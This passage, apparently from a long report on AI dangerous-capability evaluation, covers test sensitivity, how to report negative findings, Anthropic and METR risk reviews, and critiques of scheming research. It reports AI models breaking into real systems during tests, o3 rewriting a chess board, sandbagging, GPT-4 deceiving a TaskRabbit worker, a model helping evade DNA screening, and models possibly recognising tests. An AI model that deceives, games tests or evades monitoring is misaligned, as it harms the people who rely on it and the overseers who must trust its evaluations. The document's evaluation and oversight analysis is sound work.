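If the two tests miss dangers independently, both miss the capability 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the time, so together they detect it 88% of the time. The trial adds 28 percentage points for $2 million, or 14 points per $1 million. A second benchmark with the same price and sensitivity as the first looks like a much better purchase, because it would raise detection from 60% to 84%, a gain of 24 points, or 60 points per $1 million.

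But two benchmarks in the same format will often miss the same things. If m1 and m2 are the tests' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses,

P(both miss) = m1 × m2 + ρ × √[m1(1 − m1) × m2(1 − m2)]

| Added to the first benchmark | Correlation of misses | Combined sensitivity | Points added per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second benchmark | 0 | 84% | 60 |
| Second benchmark | 0.5 | 72% | 30 |
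| Second benchmark | 0.9 | 62% | 6 |
| Trial | 0 | 88% | 14 |
| Trial | 0.2 | 84% | 12 |
| Trial | 0.5 | 77% | 8 |

If the trial's misses correlate at 0.2 with the first benchmark's, the trial is a better purchase than a second benchmark once the two benchmarks' misses correlate above about 0.8. Nobody has published such correlations for dangerous-capability tests. Righetti notes that models' benchmark scores appear highly correlated even across different subjects, so a second benchmark may add little. Evaluators could estimate the correlation by running both tests on the same reference models and counting how often both miss.

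A committee that needs a sensitivity of 80% may have to pay for the trial even if its yield per dollar is poor, because two overlapping benchmarks cannot reach that level. It should also expect more false alarms from using two tests. If each test has a specificity of 90% and their false alarms are independent, the pair has a specificity of 81%. Even so, for the release committee that began with a 10% suspicion, adding the trial at a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about $18 million.

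### When to stop and when to spend more

Evaluators usually decide in advance how many times to run each question, and run easy and hard questions equally often. AISI's free tool, optstop, instead adjusts the number of runs as results come in (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). After each batch of results, it calculates a range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It stops repeating a question, or a whole group of questions, when the range is narrow enough or has almost stopped shrinking.

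Pilditch tested optimal stopping on nine combinations of scoring method and difficulty, each with about 200 questions and ten runs per question. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten runs per question was a generous plan, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that the savings would be smaller with fewer planned runs.

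Evaluators looking for a rare success need to be careful that optstop doesn't stop too early. The experiment used a target width of five percentage points. It takes 59 failures in a row to bring the 95% upper bound on the success rate down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. As a safeguard, when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop runs for longer by multiplying the width of the range by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine combinations had a success rate that low, although Pilditch examined the safeguard separately. An evaluator whose threshold is one success in 1,000 should set a much narrower target from the start.

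The tool reduces the number of repeated runs but does not justify cutting each run short, since some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to AISI. Pilditch suggests using the savings to test for rare events and to run tasks at the edge of a model's abilities.

Regulators decide how much testing other people must pay for. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. EU law also requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain that this could mean a test must meet three conditions. It must be suitable, meaning informative enough about the risk; necessary, meaning that no cheaper or less intrusive test would be as effective; and balanced,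 meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

They apply this to three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which pieces of code contain the planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but succeeding with it proves little. BountyBench is more realistic and harder to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws and appears to be the most expensive. All three can count as necessary, because each offers a level of effectiveness that the others can't match for the same burden. A regulator could ask for the cheapest test first and require the others only if the model does well or there are other signs of danger.

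How much a screening test saves depends on how many models fail it and so skip the full test. Suppose the screen costs $0.1 million and the full test $2 million. If 70% of models fail the screen, the average cost per model is $0.7 million. If only 5% fail, the average is $2 million and the screen saves nothing. The screen saves least on the strongest models, which worry regulators most, because they are the least likely to fail it.

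Testing in stages also loses some sensitivity, because the evaluator finds a danger only if both stages detect it. A screen that catches 95% of dangerous models, followed by a full test that catches 80% of those, finds 76% overall. Mougan and colleagues want testing to continue until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. They also say a regulator should consider how far a developer created its own constraints. On that view, a company that chose a launch date leaving four days for testing could not easily object that a proper test would take too long.

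### How a small budget delays the alarm

Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated what happens when evaluators can't afford their hardest tasks. The simulation assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, as it did until early 2025. In Bova's data, a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to run. At constant prices, the cost of testing models at the limit of their abilities would therefore more than triple each year, and a flat budget would soon cover only the easier tasks.

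The threshold in the simulation was a task that takes a person about two weeks. When evaluators dropped the hardest tasks and reported a score weighted by difficulty, as many do now, they detected that models had crossed the threshold late, and sometimes not at all. The delay disappeared when they instead estimated a model's ability from a curve fitted to show how success falls as tasks get longer.

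The simulation is biased towards this method because Bova's simulated models all follow exactly the kind of curve that the evaluators fit, with the same steepness. Real models' curves varied a good deal in steepness. An evaluator who has only tested tasks of up to a day's work is guessing when they extend the curve to two weeks, but a guess with a stated error is still better than a score that can't reach the threshold.

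*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, an earlier paper by Bova and two colleagues, uses a model to show why evaluators should keep building tests beyond the danger threshold. In one invented example, weak tests covering every level of danger have just under a 10% chance of missing that an AI model has crossed the threshold. That chance rises to 40% if the tests become much weaker soon after the threshold, because evaluators lose most of their later opportunities to notice. But if evaluators spend everything on tests for the most severe dangers, they can't see AI models approaching the threshold. The researchers recommend dividing the money between tests near the current frontier and tests well beyond it.

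### What money can't buy quickly

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that some outside testers were getting days with a model when they used to get weeks. Several testers often shared one connection to the model, with a cap on usage. If the cap were five million tokens an hour, an evaluation needing 300 million would take 60 hours, and a larger budget would not make it faster.

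Some test materials have become very expensive. A company asked the evaluation firm EquiStamp to build a harder cybersecurity test from serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and if a model exploited none of them, the upper bound on its success rate would still be 14%. Containment also costs money. That same month, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test.

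Public funding has grown, at least in Britain. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for AISI in October, worth $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At Active Site's price, that would pay for two trials a year for more than 40 years. Righetti thinks the main obstacle to more trials is finding people who can run them well, and the British figures support that.

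AISI still can't make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days, longer than some testers get with a model before its release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

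The American government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has been less settled. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A month later CAISI's director resigned after three months in the job (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

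### A permanent team or a fee for each report

A funder can pay for each trial separately or fund a permanent team. Suppose a one-off trial costs $1.9 million, while a permanent team costs $1 million a year plus $0.9 million for each trial it runs. With one trial a year, the two arrangements cost the same. With two a year, as Righetti proposes, the permanent team saves $1 million a year. With one every two years, it costs $0.5 million a year more than paying for trials separately.

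That comparison leaves out how quickly a permanent team can start. SecureBio could report preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after getting access only because it already had the staff and the tests. A funder who waits for a new model before commissioning a report will usually be too late to affect the release. A permanent team can also keep reference models and rerun them whenever it changes a test.

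Paying per report lets a funder try a new evaluator without a long commitment, or buy a skill that a permanent team would seldom need. Shared tools make this cheaper. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and argue that government support for it would lower costs for new firms.

A government could reasonably combine a steady grant for staff, equipment and control runs with a reserve for larger tests when a cheaper one is inconclusive. The grant would need regular review, because a permanent team can become complacent or keep running tests that can no longer detect anything. The French study suggests how to do this. Every year or two, the funder would ask whether another design could provide the same sensitivity for less money, and would cut the grant if one could, but not just because the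 tests had found nothing that year.

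## How to write a negative finding down

Most funders and release committees read the evaluator's report but never watch the test, so a careless sentence can lead them to mistake weak evidence for an all-clear. Financial auditors have the same difficulty, since most of their reports are clean. They use a few standard wordings, each tied to a certain amount of work.

### What auditors write when they find nothing

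In a full audit, the auditor gives "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts are right. Auditing standards define this as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The auditor checks individual transactions, counts stock and asks banks to confirm balances. If the evidence is good enough, the auditor states an opinion that the accounts are fair "in all material respects".

A review is cheaper and gives only limited assurance. The accountant mostly questions managers and looks for figures that don't make sense, then writes that "nothing has come to our attention" that suggests the accounts are materially wrong. An accountant who had barely looked could truthfully write the same sentence, so the report also has to describe the work done.

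Both statements depend on materiality. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors often start from about 5% of profit before tax, so for a company with a profit of $100 million, errors totalling less than $5 million would not usually prevent a clean opinion. They plan their work around a lower figure, perhaps $3.75 million, because small undetected errors may add up. For an AI model, the developer's threshold corresponds to the $5 million, and a safety margin below it corresponds to the gap between the two figures. Just as a small sum can be material if it conceals fraud, a small uplift can matter a great deal if the weapon could kill thousands of people.

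An auditor who can't give a clean opinion has three alternatives. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a named problem. In an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects them. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion because evidence is missing on matters that could affect the accounts as a whole.

| Auditor's conclusion | Equivalent for an AI model | Example |
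|---|---|---|
| Clean opinion, reasonable assurance | Negative finding | Uplift is below the threshold, and the evaluator has measured how often the test detects uplift of that size |
| Clean review, limited assurance | Null result, with the search described | Two experts tried for three days and got no dangerous help, but nobody knows the detection rate |
| Qualified opinion | Negative finding with a named exception | Uplift is below the threshold, but nobody tested the model with web access |
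| Disclaimer | Inconclusive result | The trial was too small to exclude an uplift above the threshold |
| Adverse opinion | Danger found | Uplift is above the threshold |

Whether a gap calls for an exception or a disclaimer depends on how much danger it could hide. The hunters who lacked workstation logs could not search for the methods that skilled intruders prefer, so it would have been misleading to call the missing logs a minor exception to a clean result.

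An evaluator who asks questions for an afternoon and then writes "the model provides no uplift" is using the first row's wording with only enough evidence for the second. AISI once thought the science too young for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe, which would rule out the first row. That view seems right for a whole system but too strict for a narrow claim backed by a measured detection rate.

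### What to put in the report

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Developers who follow it explain the threat and say which scores would rule the capability in or out. They describe the questions, grading, exact model version, safeguards and elicitation. They report the scores with a measure of uncertainty, and either compare them with human performance or explain why they haven't.

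The last part of the checklist, on interpretation, is the part a release committee most needs. Developers should say what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they wrote this down before testing. They should also predict how near-term models will perform, say how long they had to interpret the results before release, and describe any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

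McCaslin and colleagues judge only how a test is reported. Their checklist has no entry for a detection rate measured on a positive control, so a developer could answer every question on it about a test that would never have found anything.

Kaur's template in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* fills that gap. The evaluator completes its 22 entries once for each kind of harm and each model. The entries include the number of independent trials and of harmful outputs, the upper bound, the procedure's success rates against dangerous and acceptable models, and the strongest claim that the test supports. If a harm is too rare for any feasible benchmark, Kaur wants the evaluator to write what an auditor would call a disclaimer, stating that clean results can't settle the matter and naming the evidence they are relying on instead.

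Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the documents included the information about correlated results that a reader needs to interpret such numbers. Kaur also says that a developer already has everything needed to fill in the template. This is optimistic, because a developer that has never run its test on a reference model has no detection rate to report.

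Ten kinds of harm would produce 220 entries per model, and few committee members would read them all. The next table lists what a non-specialist needs, in order.

| Question | Where McCaslin and colleagues cover it | Where Kaur covers it |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is absent, and below what level? | Threat, and scores that would rule it in or out | Kind of harm, and strongest claim supported |
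| How large could the danger still be? | Measure of uncertainty | Upper bound |
| Would the test have found it? | Elicitation only | Success rates against dangerous and acceptable models |
| Under what conditions? | Model version, safeguards, elicitation | Type of procedure, and what counts as one trial |
| When does the finding expire? | Prediction about near-term models | No entry |
| What would reverse it? | Evidence that would prove it wrong | No entry |
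| What decision does it support? | Overall conclusion about risk | Strength of evidence required, with the loss ratio behind it |

The first three answers matter most because the later ones can't make up for a missing one. For example, a precise description of the model's settings is little use to a committee that doesn't know whether the test works. Neither standard requires an expiry date, although a developer that predicts how the next models will perform has most of the information it needs to set one.

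### Arguing that a model can't do it

Developers use negative findings in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. The simplest is the inability argument, that the model could not cause a particular harm even if nothing restrained it. To make this argument, the developer lists the routes to that harm. For each route, the developer chooses a task that anyone taking it would have to complete, and shows that the model can neither do the task nor help much with it.

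An inability argument needs only one essential task per route, so the developer can choose the task that is easiest to test well. But the argument fails if the list of routes is incomplete, if there is a way around the task, or if the test was too weak. Each test therefore needs its own upper bound and detection rate.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses an argument of this kind about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The first of its eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recounts the evidence that the models are bad at reasoning without writing out the steps and at disguising what they do. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false.

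Mowshowitz objects that the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise. This objection applies especially to inability arguments about concealment, because the ability being tested is the one that would let a model cheat to pass. It applies less to inability arguments about laboratory skills, at least when people do the work and only ask the model for advice.

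### The complaint of 2025

Stein-Perlman (2025) complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers published scores without explaining why the scores indicated safety. OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and scored so high on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was reaching its ceiling. OpenAI did not say what result would have led it to conclude that o3 could meaningfully help novices. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities and shared scores from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

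When writing about an earlier model, Anthropic said it no longer considered the biology benchmark LAB-Bench able to rule out danger. It left this warning out of its report on Claude 4 and did not explain why.

Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already got 0.51 from the previous model. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind changed its score on a similar test from about 0.15 to 0.72 by counting several attempts at each task instead of one, so a reader who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated the model.

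One reader defended Anthropic's very high thresholds, arguing that benchmarks leave out long-term memory and learning, so a model has to score extremely well before the score means anything in practice. If so, that is a reason to trust benchmarks less both as evidence of danger and as evidence of safety. The same reader could not see why, on this view, Anthropic had treated one Claude 4 model as possibly dangerous and the other as safe.

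Stein-Perlman doubted that better reports would change much, because companies' safeguards and release decisions seemed to depend little on their test results. OpenAI's precautions for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 later that summer are some evidence against this.

In February 2026, Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports that explain its reasoning at length. This only partly addresses the complaint. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that the risk from models automating research was very low, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

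### SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio reported its test conditions best. It tested several versions of the same underlying model and gave separate results for each. An early version with its outer filters switched off refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade DNA-order screening. A version with no biological safeguards refused none of them, and every version with the full public safeguards refused them all. The statement "The model refuses to help evade screening" would therefore have been true of only some versions.

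SecureBio also explained that its knowledge scores leave out the questions a model refused. The scores therefore measure what the model knows when it answers, rather than what a member of the public could get from it. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's best performance, but SecureBio kept control of the methods and checked its work against AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments.

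A refusal rate of 100% is a null result, so readers need to know how many requests were made, to calculate an upper bound on the rate of compliance, and what counted as a refusal. GPT-6.2 sometimes swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping with the evasion. SecureBio warned that the same help might work for a harmful sequence, so counting the swap as a refusal would have made the model look safer than it was.

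SecureBio considered its most consequential finding to be that the early version failed to refuse. It also reported that the model's biological abilities showed mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change". A committee could use this as a negative finding only if it knew how large a change would have counted as a step. Even then, the finding would describe only how the model differed from earlier models, which were already far better than experts on several tests, so it would not show that the model poses no danger.

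### Anthropic corrects its February conclusion

In February, Anthropic rated the chemical and biological risk from its models very low. In August, it raised that rating to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains why. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic admitted that in February it had not considered these platforms a source of risk.

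This correction was like a company restating past accounts after finding a serious error. In the same August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the current risk from misalignment to "low", from "very low" in February. That change is easy to confuse with the correction, but it was a new judgment about newer models after several security incidents. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the rating because it had become less certain.

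Mowshowitz points out that neither label has an agreed numerical meaning. Anthropic could have given a range of probabilities for each, even a wide one. Without those ranges, readers can tell that the risk went up but not whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold.

Readers can work out a lot about a negative finding when the developer publishes its counts, as Anthropic did for its search for past misuse. Claude Sonnet 5 examined every message people had sent through the platforms and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own staff and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

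If the 30 came from the flagged red-teaming transcripts, as many as 34 of the 378 could have been concerning, and a sample of 30 would still have had about a 5% chance of missing them all. This gap is significant because Anthropic also acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got hired by one of its contractors, and that a red-teaming job would have provided the access. The flagged red-teaming transcripts could also serve as a positive control for the search if Anthropic reported how many more the search should have flagged.

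The wording of a threshold needs a date too. In February, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons covered models that could "significantly help" attackers. By August, it covered models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so "below the threshold" had become a weaker claim. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new definition.

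Anthropic did publish some disagreement, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend. It asked a Claude model with access to internal documents to review the misalignment section, and published the model's criticisms. Claude wrote that the decision to raise the risk level had been "genuinely contested inside the company", and that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. These criticisms are useful, although a company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report, but had not done so.

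A month later, Anthropic wrote a clearer negative finding in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems during tests, but had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first step of this search selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

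The four known cases served as a positive control. The search found all four, which shows only that it finds at least 47% of such incidents, at 95% confidence. That bound assumes the cases are independent, but all four came from tests built by the same outside partner. Still, a reader can see what Anthropic searched, how it searched and why it had to search twice.

### METR's October review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion on the August misalignment rating. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would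 detect a higher risk.

An auditor who thinks the figures are probably right but lacks the evidence has to qualify the opinion or disclaim it, and may not add a best guess. METR's practice of adding one is more useful to a release committee, which has to decide even when the evidence is inadequate. But the company or a journalist may quote the guess and leave out the caveat about the evidence. Putting both in the same sentence makes that harder.

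The reason for the guess also determines how long the guess will hold. If the risk is low because the models are limited, that conclusion weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic would need to replace it with evidence about its safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and acknowledged that their review was "relatively lightweight", so it is nearer to limited than reasonable assurance. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Low risk and an uncrossed threshold are different claims, so a report should state them separately.

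### What can stay secret

A good test question about making a pathogen can teach the reader something dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues therefore suggest that developers leave hazardous details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Developers can still publish the number of trials, the upper bound, the detection rate and the expiry date, which seldom help anyone make a weapon.

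Descriptions of what a search would miss are harder to publish safely. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its internal monitoring had weaknesses, including simple ways to disable it. It reported that its models had not named these weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones. A future model might learn the details if Anthropic published them. In such cases, an outside body should see the list of weaknesses and say publicly how serious they are.

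Redaction can also make a finding look stronger. METR's reviewers saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its August report, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In its review, Claude also objected that Anthropic had removed one of the most informative incidents about the models' alignment when it could have published a more abstract account.

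In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. That is partly a safety argument, but withholding the information also protects the company's lead, and readers can't judge how much each motive mattered. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

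Readers still can't check METR's conclusion, but they know how much of it they are taking on trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, states the opposite, that nothing redacted was important to the conclusions except where noted. Every report of a negative finding that omits evidence should state whether that evidence was important to the conclusion.

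A right to veto publication is worse than a right to redact. Suppose reviewers clear 90% of acceptable models and 10% of dangerous ones, so one clean review divides the odds of danger by nine. If a developer commissions three independent reviews and publishes only a clean one, a dangerous model has a 27% chance of getting at least one. A published clean review then divides the odds by only 3.7. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, which was unfavourable, but allowed it to appear without redactions, and METR told readers about the veto. Readers can't see blocked reviews, so evaluators should refuse to grant a veto, or at least disclose it.

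### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, normally before release. They have to explain why the risks are acceptable, state their safety margins and describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. Describing those conditions is close to stating what would reverse the finding. Signatories also supply samples of the model's answers in tests and any reports by independent evaluators. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

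California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement when they release a new frontier model. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could violate this rule by presenting an inconclusive trial as proof of safety.

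The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline covers publication. The hiring deadline also falls a month before the standards are due, which is awkward because auditors need criteria before they can give an opinion.

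Neither the Californian law nor the Accord's deadlines require a developer to publish an upper bound or a detection rate. A developer could comply with both by publishing a summary from which readers can't tell whether a result was negative or inconclusive.

### A finding on one page

Suppose an AI developer is about to release a hypothetical model, Heron 2. It worries that software developers with no security training might use the model to attack the power station or waterworks where they work. Before testing, it decided to restrict the model's network-security features to vetted users if the model raised such people's success rate by 10 percentage points or more.

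The developer ran a trial with three groups of 200 people. The first group had the internet, the second had the internet and the model, and the third had the internet and a guide written by security specialists. The third group was a positive control, included to show that the task was easy enough for good help to make a difference. The developer also mixed invented submissions with the real ones to test the graders.

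| | Heron 2: help with moving through a company network |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model raises the success rate of software developers without security training by less than 10 percentage points, compared with the internet alone. |
| Result | 12 of 200 people succeeded with the model and 10 of 200 without it. |
| Upper bound | 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, or 6 after allowing for grading errors. |
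| Detection rate | Graders recognised 45 of 46 planted successes (at least 90%) and wrongly passed none of 60 planted failures (at most 5%). People with the specialists' guide succeeded 18% of the time, so the trial could register help slightly above the threshold. |
| Conditions | Version of 2 November 2026, with refusals removed, web search and a tool for running code. Each person worked alone for up to 16 hours with up to 50 million tokens. |
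| Not covered | People with security training, teams, and anyone who has the model's weights. |
| Withheld | The network design and the guide. A government institute has seen both and confirms the figures. |
| Disagreement | One of five reviewers thought 16 hours too short. |
| Expiry date | 1 June 2027, or the release of a new version or tool, if that is sooner. |
| What would reverse it | A sound trial showing a rise of 10 points or more. A new elicitation method that doubles the model's score on similar tasks would suspend the finding until a retest. |
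| Decision supported | General release without vetting users. The finding does not support publishing the weights. |
| Responsible | The head of evaluations and the outside evaluator, both named. |

If graders recognise only 90% of successes and wrongly pass 5% of failures, the measured difference between the groups is 85% of the real one. Dividing the 5-point bound by 0.85 to allow for these errors gives about 6 points, still well below 10.

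If 20 people had succeeded with the model instead of 12, the adjusted bound would have been about 11 points. The evaluator would then have had to replace the claim with "inconclusive", and the page would no longer have supported release without vetting.

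## Measures that reward neither false alarm nor false reassurance

Suppose the evaluator of Heron 2 had earned a bonus for each danger found. However small the uplift, the 200 sets of notes would have included an alarming conversation to put at the top of the report. An evaluator whose next contract depended on Heron 2 launching on time would have had the opposite incentive, and might have reported "no uplift" even if the trial had been too small to establish that.

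The bonus encourages manufactured alarm, meaning warnings that somebody produces or inflates for the reward, while the contract encourages false reassurance. Neither evaluator has to lie, because an evaluation involves dozens of choices that could reasonably go either way.

### Paying for findings

Testing for more dangers makes a false alarm more likely. If an evaluator tests a harmless model for 20 dangers, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A strict correction for the number of tests would lower this to about 5%, but Vaccaro and colleagues worry about hiding real effects, so they recommend reporting results both with and without it. Reporting both protects readers only if the evaluator also lists the tests that found nothing.

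A loosely defined threshold also lets evaluators choose the result they want. Researchers who study emergent misalignment train a model on a narrow set of bad examples, then count how often it gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Usually another AI model scores the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. For the same model, an evaluator who wanted a finding could report the higher figure, and one who wanted to avoid controversy at launch could report the lower.

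Researchers who leave out the baseline can mistake ordinary behaviour for a finding. Gupta and colleagues also trained a small open model on harmless but odd material, with unpopular aesthetic preferences in one case and scatological themes in the other. The judge still counted 5.88% and 4.52% of the model's coherent answers as misaligned, respectively. A researcher who found 6% after training a model on harmful examples, and never ran this comparison, might report a danger that almost any unusual training would produce. Red teams often leave out the baseline too. Vaccaro and colleagues note that red-team reports rarely measure what a motivated person could do with an ordinary web search.

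Anecdotes spread furthest. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how the model tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. The New York Times repeated the story in an article headlined "How Could AI Destroy Humanity". *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) adds two details that people seldom repeat. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, and the researcher also used the site on the model's behalf because the model could not browse the web.

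### The argument over scheming

Summerfield and colleagues at AISI criticised research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that a model's developers did not intend. They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", researchers took it as evidence of real language without working out how often such pairs would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who began as an enthusiast, later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Funders abandoned the field after he published his negative results.

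Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in work on AI. In one study of models playing chess against a strong program, the researchers counted unexpected moves as possible hacking, although a bad move would look the same. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, so Summerfield and colleagues accept the claim for that model. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers and the models did, which may show only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues also point out that a small, close-knit group of people already worried about advanced AI wrote most of these papers, and that few had gone through peer review.

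A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers agreed that claims about how often a model misbehaves need a control condition, but argued that red teams are often trying to disprove a claim that a model always follows its rules, which takes only one counterexample. This is right, as long as nobody then cites the counterexample as evidence of how often the model misbehaves. The researcher also rejected the complaint about words such as "deceive" and "pretend", arguing that papers without them would be much harder to understand and no more scientific.

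Wording matters more when findings are rewarded, because stronger wording is the easiest way to inflate a result. Gupta and colleagues suggest that researchers declare in advance whether they mean to show what the model does, what harm follows from it, or why the model does it. A paper that has shown only what the model does should not use language that implies intent. This seems a better rule than banning such language, since some experiments do test for intent.

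*Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that many experiments lack realism and hypotheses, but still regards the behaviour they revealed as a genuine concern. It proposes monitoring real incidents. Anthropic's search of its transcripts for break-ins is a step in that direction because it gave readers a count, which the TaskRabbit story did not.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many alarms stop reading them properly. The best evidence comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for intruders. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts generated at an American supercomputing centre from 2018 to 2022. The centre's nine-person team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, or at least about 2,700 per person, although software handled some of them from 2020.

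Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were benign triggers, which correctly match a rule but have an innocent explanation. For example, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that the organisation has decided to keep. The network alerts also could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

The centre's records also show why nobody should pay per alert. One break-in in November 2021 set off more than a thousand alerts, nearly all of the same type.

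A very accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*). For example, a detector might catch 99% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless events. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, a million events will include 100 attacks, and the detector will raise 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. An analyst who opens an alert then has about a 1% chance of finding an attack.

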